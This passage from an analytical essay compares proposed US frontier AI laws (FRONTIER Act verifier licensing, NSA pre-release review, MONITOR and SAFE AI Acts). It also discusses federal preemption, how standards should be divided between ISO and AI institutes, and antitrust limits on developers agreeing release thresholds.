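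- Very large developers must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework, followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This covers models used only inside the company. A developer is in this group if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.

The second check goes beyond most current audits. An annual compliance audit could approve both of the developers described earlier, whose models score 45%, even though one sets its threshold at 50% and the other at 30%. A licensed verifier would have to say whether 50% is too high.

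But two verifiers might give different answers. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this model of licensing, praises the bill for setting one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, while letting verifiers compete to improve their methods. "Adequate" is about as vague as the wording in company frameworks, so verifiers could disagree about what it requires, as developers do now. A developer could also shop around for a lenient verifier. Fathom responds that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. This is a slow remedy for catastrophic risks, because a verifier could be too lenient for years before anything went wrong.

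A clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would better prevent developers from shopping around for lenient auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers, so an auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the company it audits. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly, and companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the work. The clearinghouse would need a rule for developers that opt out, or the least careful ones could avoid it.

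Licensing could also create a bottleneck. Amuse on X imagines a market in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. The bill's sponsors anticipated some of this by having Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, review the market's capacity every year. A review would identify a shortage but wouldn't increase the supply of experts such as virologists.

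The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a private market is necessary. Commenting on a similar blueprint, it points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry. The Federation worries about the independence of government agencies too, because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to expose them to more partisan influence. CAISI's recent history supports that concern, since the White House removed the center's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April 2026, according to Transformer.

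### Mandatory government evaluation

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the government examine models itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check for capabilities that could aid cyberattacks or the use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release a model. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review.

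If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from endless delay, but the review then depends on the agency having enough staff to finish on time. In the earlier example, five developers each release four models in seven weeks. If every release counted and every review took 30 days, the NSA would have about 12 models under review at any time. An overstretched agency could miss the deadline on a dangerous model and so let it through.

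Three other proposals would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's December comparison. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

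| Proposal | Who evaluates | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, under a federal regulator | Suspend or restrict development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Make release depend on its recommendations |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Approve or refuse a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block dangerous models and limit the growth of capabilities |

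WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. That power would not cover a case in which a verifier finds that a company's threshold is too high but no catastrophe is imminent. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems earlier.

Federal law could also unify standards by overriding state laws, but this has caused some of the strongest opposition. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep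 state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A federal ceiling would give developers one set of rules, but if Congress chose a weak test, no state could require a stronger one. Under a federal floor, states could add their own tests, so developers might still face extra ones in California or New York. The floor seems safer while nobody knows which tests work best, and the extra cost to developers should be modest as long as states copy one another's wording, as New York largely did with California's.

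None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress starts in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the party's work on AI will take, partly because some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel that would reduce their authority.

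### The case for several standards

A single standard can commit developers to a flawed test. If a regulator had written SWE-bench Verified into law in 2024 as the official measure of coding ability, developers would have had to keep using it in 2026, after OpenAI had found serious faults in many of its tasks and stopped using it. Having several standards also makes developers' tests less likely to miss the same problems.

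This is a strong argument for variety in tests but a much weaker one for variety in reporting. Nobody learns anything when two companies use "attack success rate" to mean different things. Learning from different tests also requires comparing their results, which is hard when developers leave out their settings. A common reporting format would therefore make a variety of tests more useful.

The argument for letting developers experiment is even weaker for thresholds. A developer whose new prompt works poorly loses an afternoon, but if it sets its threshold for biological weapons too high, it could discover the mistake through an attack on people who never agreed to the experiment.

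In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi offer a way to keep some flexibility without leaving everything to developers. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and recommend that formal bodies such as ISO handle "trailing-edge" issues, which experts already understand fairly well. AI institutes and industry groups would write the detailed technical specifications for faster-moving "leading-edge" issues.

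For the biology test, an ISO standard might require every developer to define the threat, hold back some questions for the final score, justify its threshold and have an outsider check the result. UK AISI or a similar body could then specify the questions, the number of attempts and the elicitation methods, and revise them every few months. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in 34 months, so an ISO standard that specified the questions and methods itself could be out of date by the time it was published.

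Roberts and Ziosi argue that slow bodies such as ISO should still be involved in setting safety standards. Newer organisations displaced ISO in setting internet standards, but companies needed those standards for their products to connect, as with Wi-Fi, and have less reason to adopt safety standards without pressure. Governments can supply that pressure, because they are used to citing ISO standards in law and relying on its certificates.

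Their case study was fairness in language models, and they don't claim it represents every AI risk. Fairness depends heavily on local values and law. One interviewee said that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain. It might be easier to agree on a standard for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, because governments broadly agree that it shouldn't.

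The proposal has a more serious problem with participation. Interviewees complained that large technology companies pay people to work full-time on formal standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours a week. But ISO at least has open procedures and a vote for each country. Many of the faster institutions have no such rules, and the Frontier Model Forum is run by its members. Under this division of work, the institutions where outsiders have the least say would set the number of attempts, which can change a score by 50 points. Public institutes are therefore better placed than industry groups to write the specifications for dangerous capabilities, if they publish drafts and answer comments.

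### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between rival companies that unreasonably restrain trade, even if they are meant to improve safety. Courts usually judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition, and a common AI test can help competition by letting buyers compare products.

The antitrust risk grows when an agreement affects what companies sell. Five developers that agree to allow five attempts at each biology question can each still decide what to do about the score. An agreement not to release any model that scores above 50% would keep products off the market. Even if the developers had a strong safety reason, a court could ask whether the rule went further than necessary or happened to exclude a smaller rival.

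Companies have used standards to shut out competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law. A group of leading AI developers could similarly choose a test that only the largest companies could afford.

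Open procedures lower the legal risk. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards organisations can face if they notify the government and their procedures are open and balanced, but this protection does not cover the companies taking part. Private meetings between the signatories of the White House accord would probably not qualify.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by agreeing on methods and leaving thresholds to someone else. If Congress or a regulator set the 50% limit, each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. An independent standards body could also recommend a limit for each developer to adopt or reject on its own. Developers can therefore adopt many common tests without breaking competition law, but they have a good reason to want governments to decide which results should stop a release.
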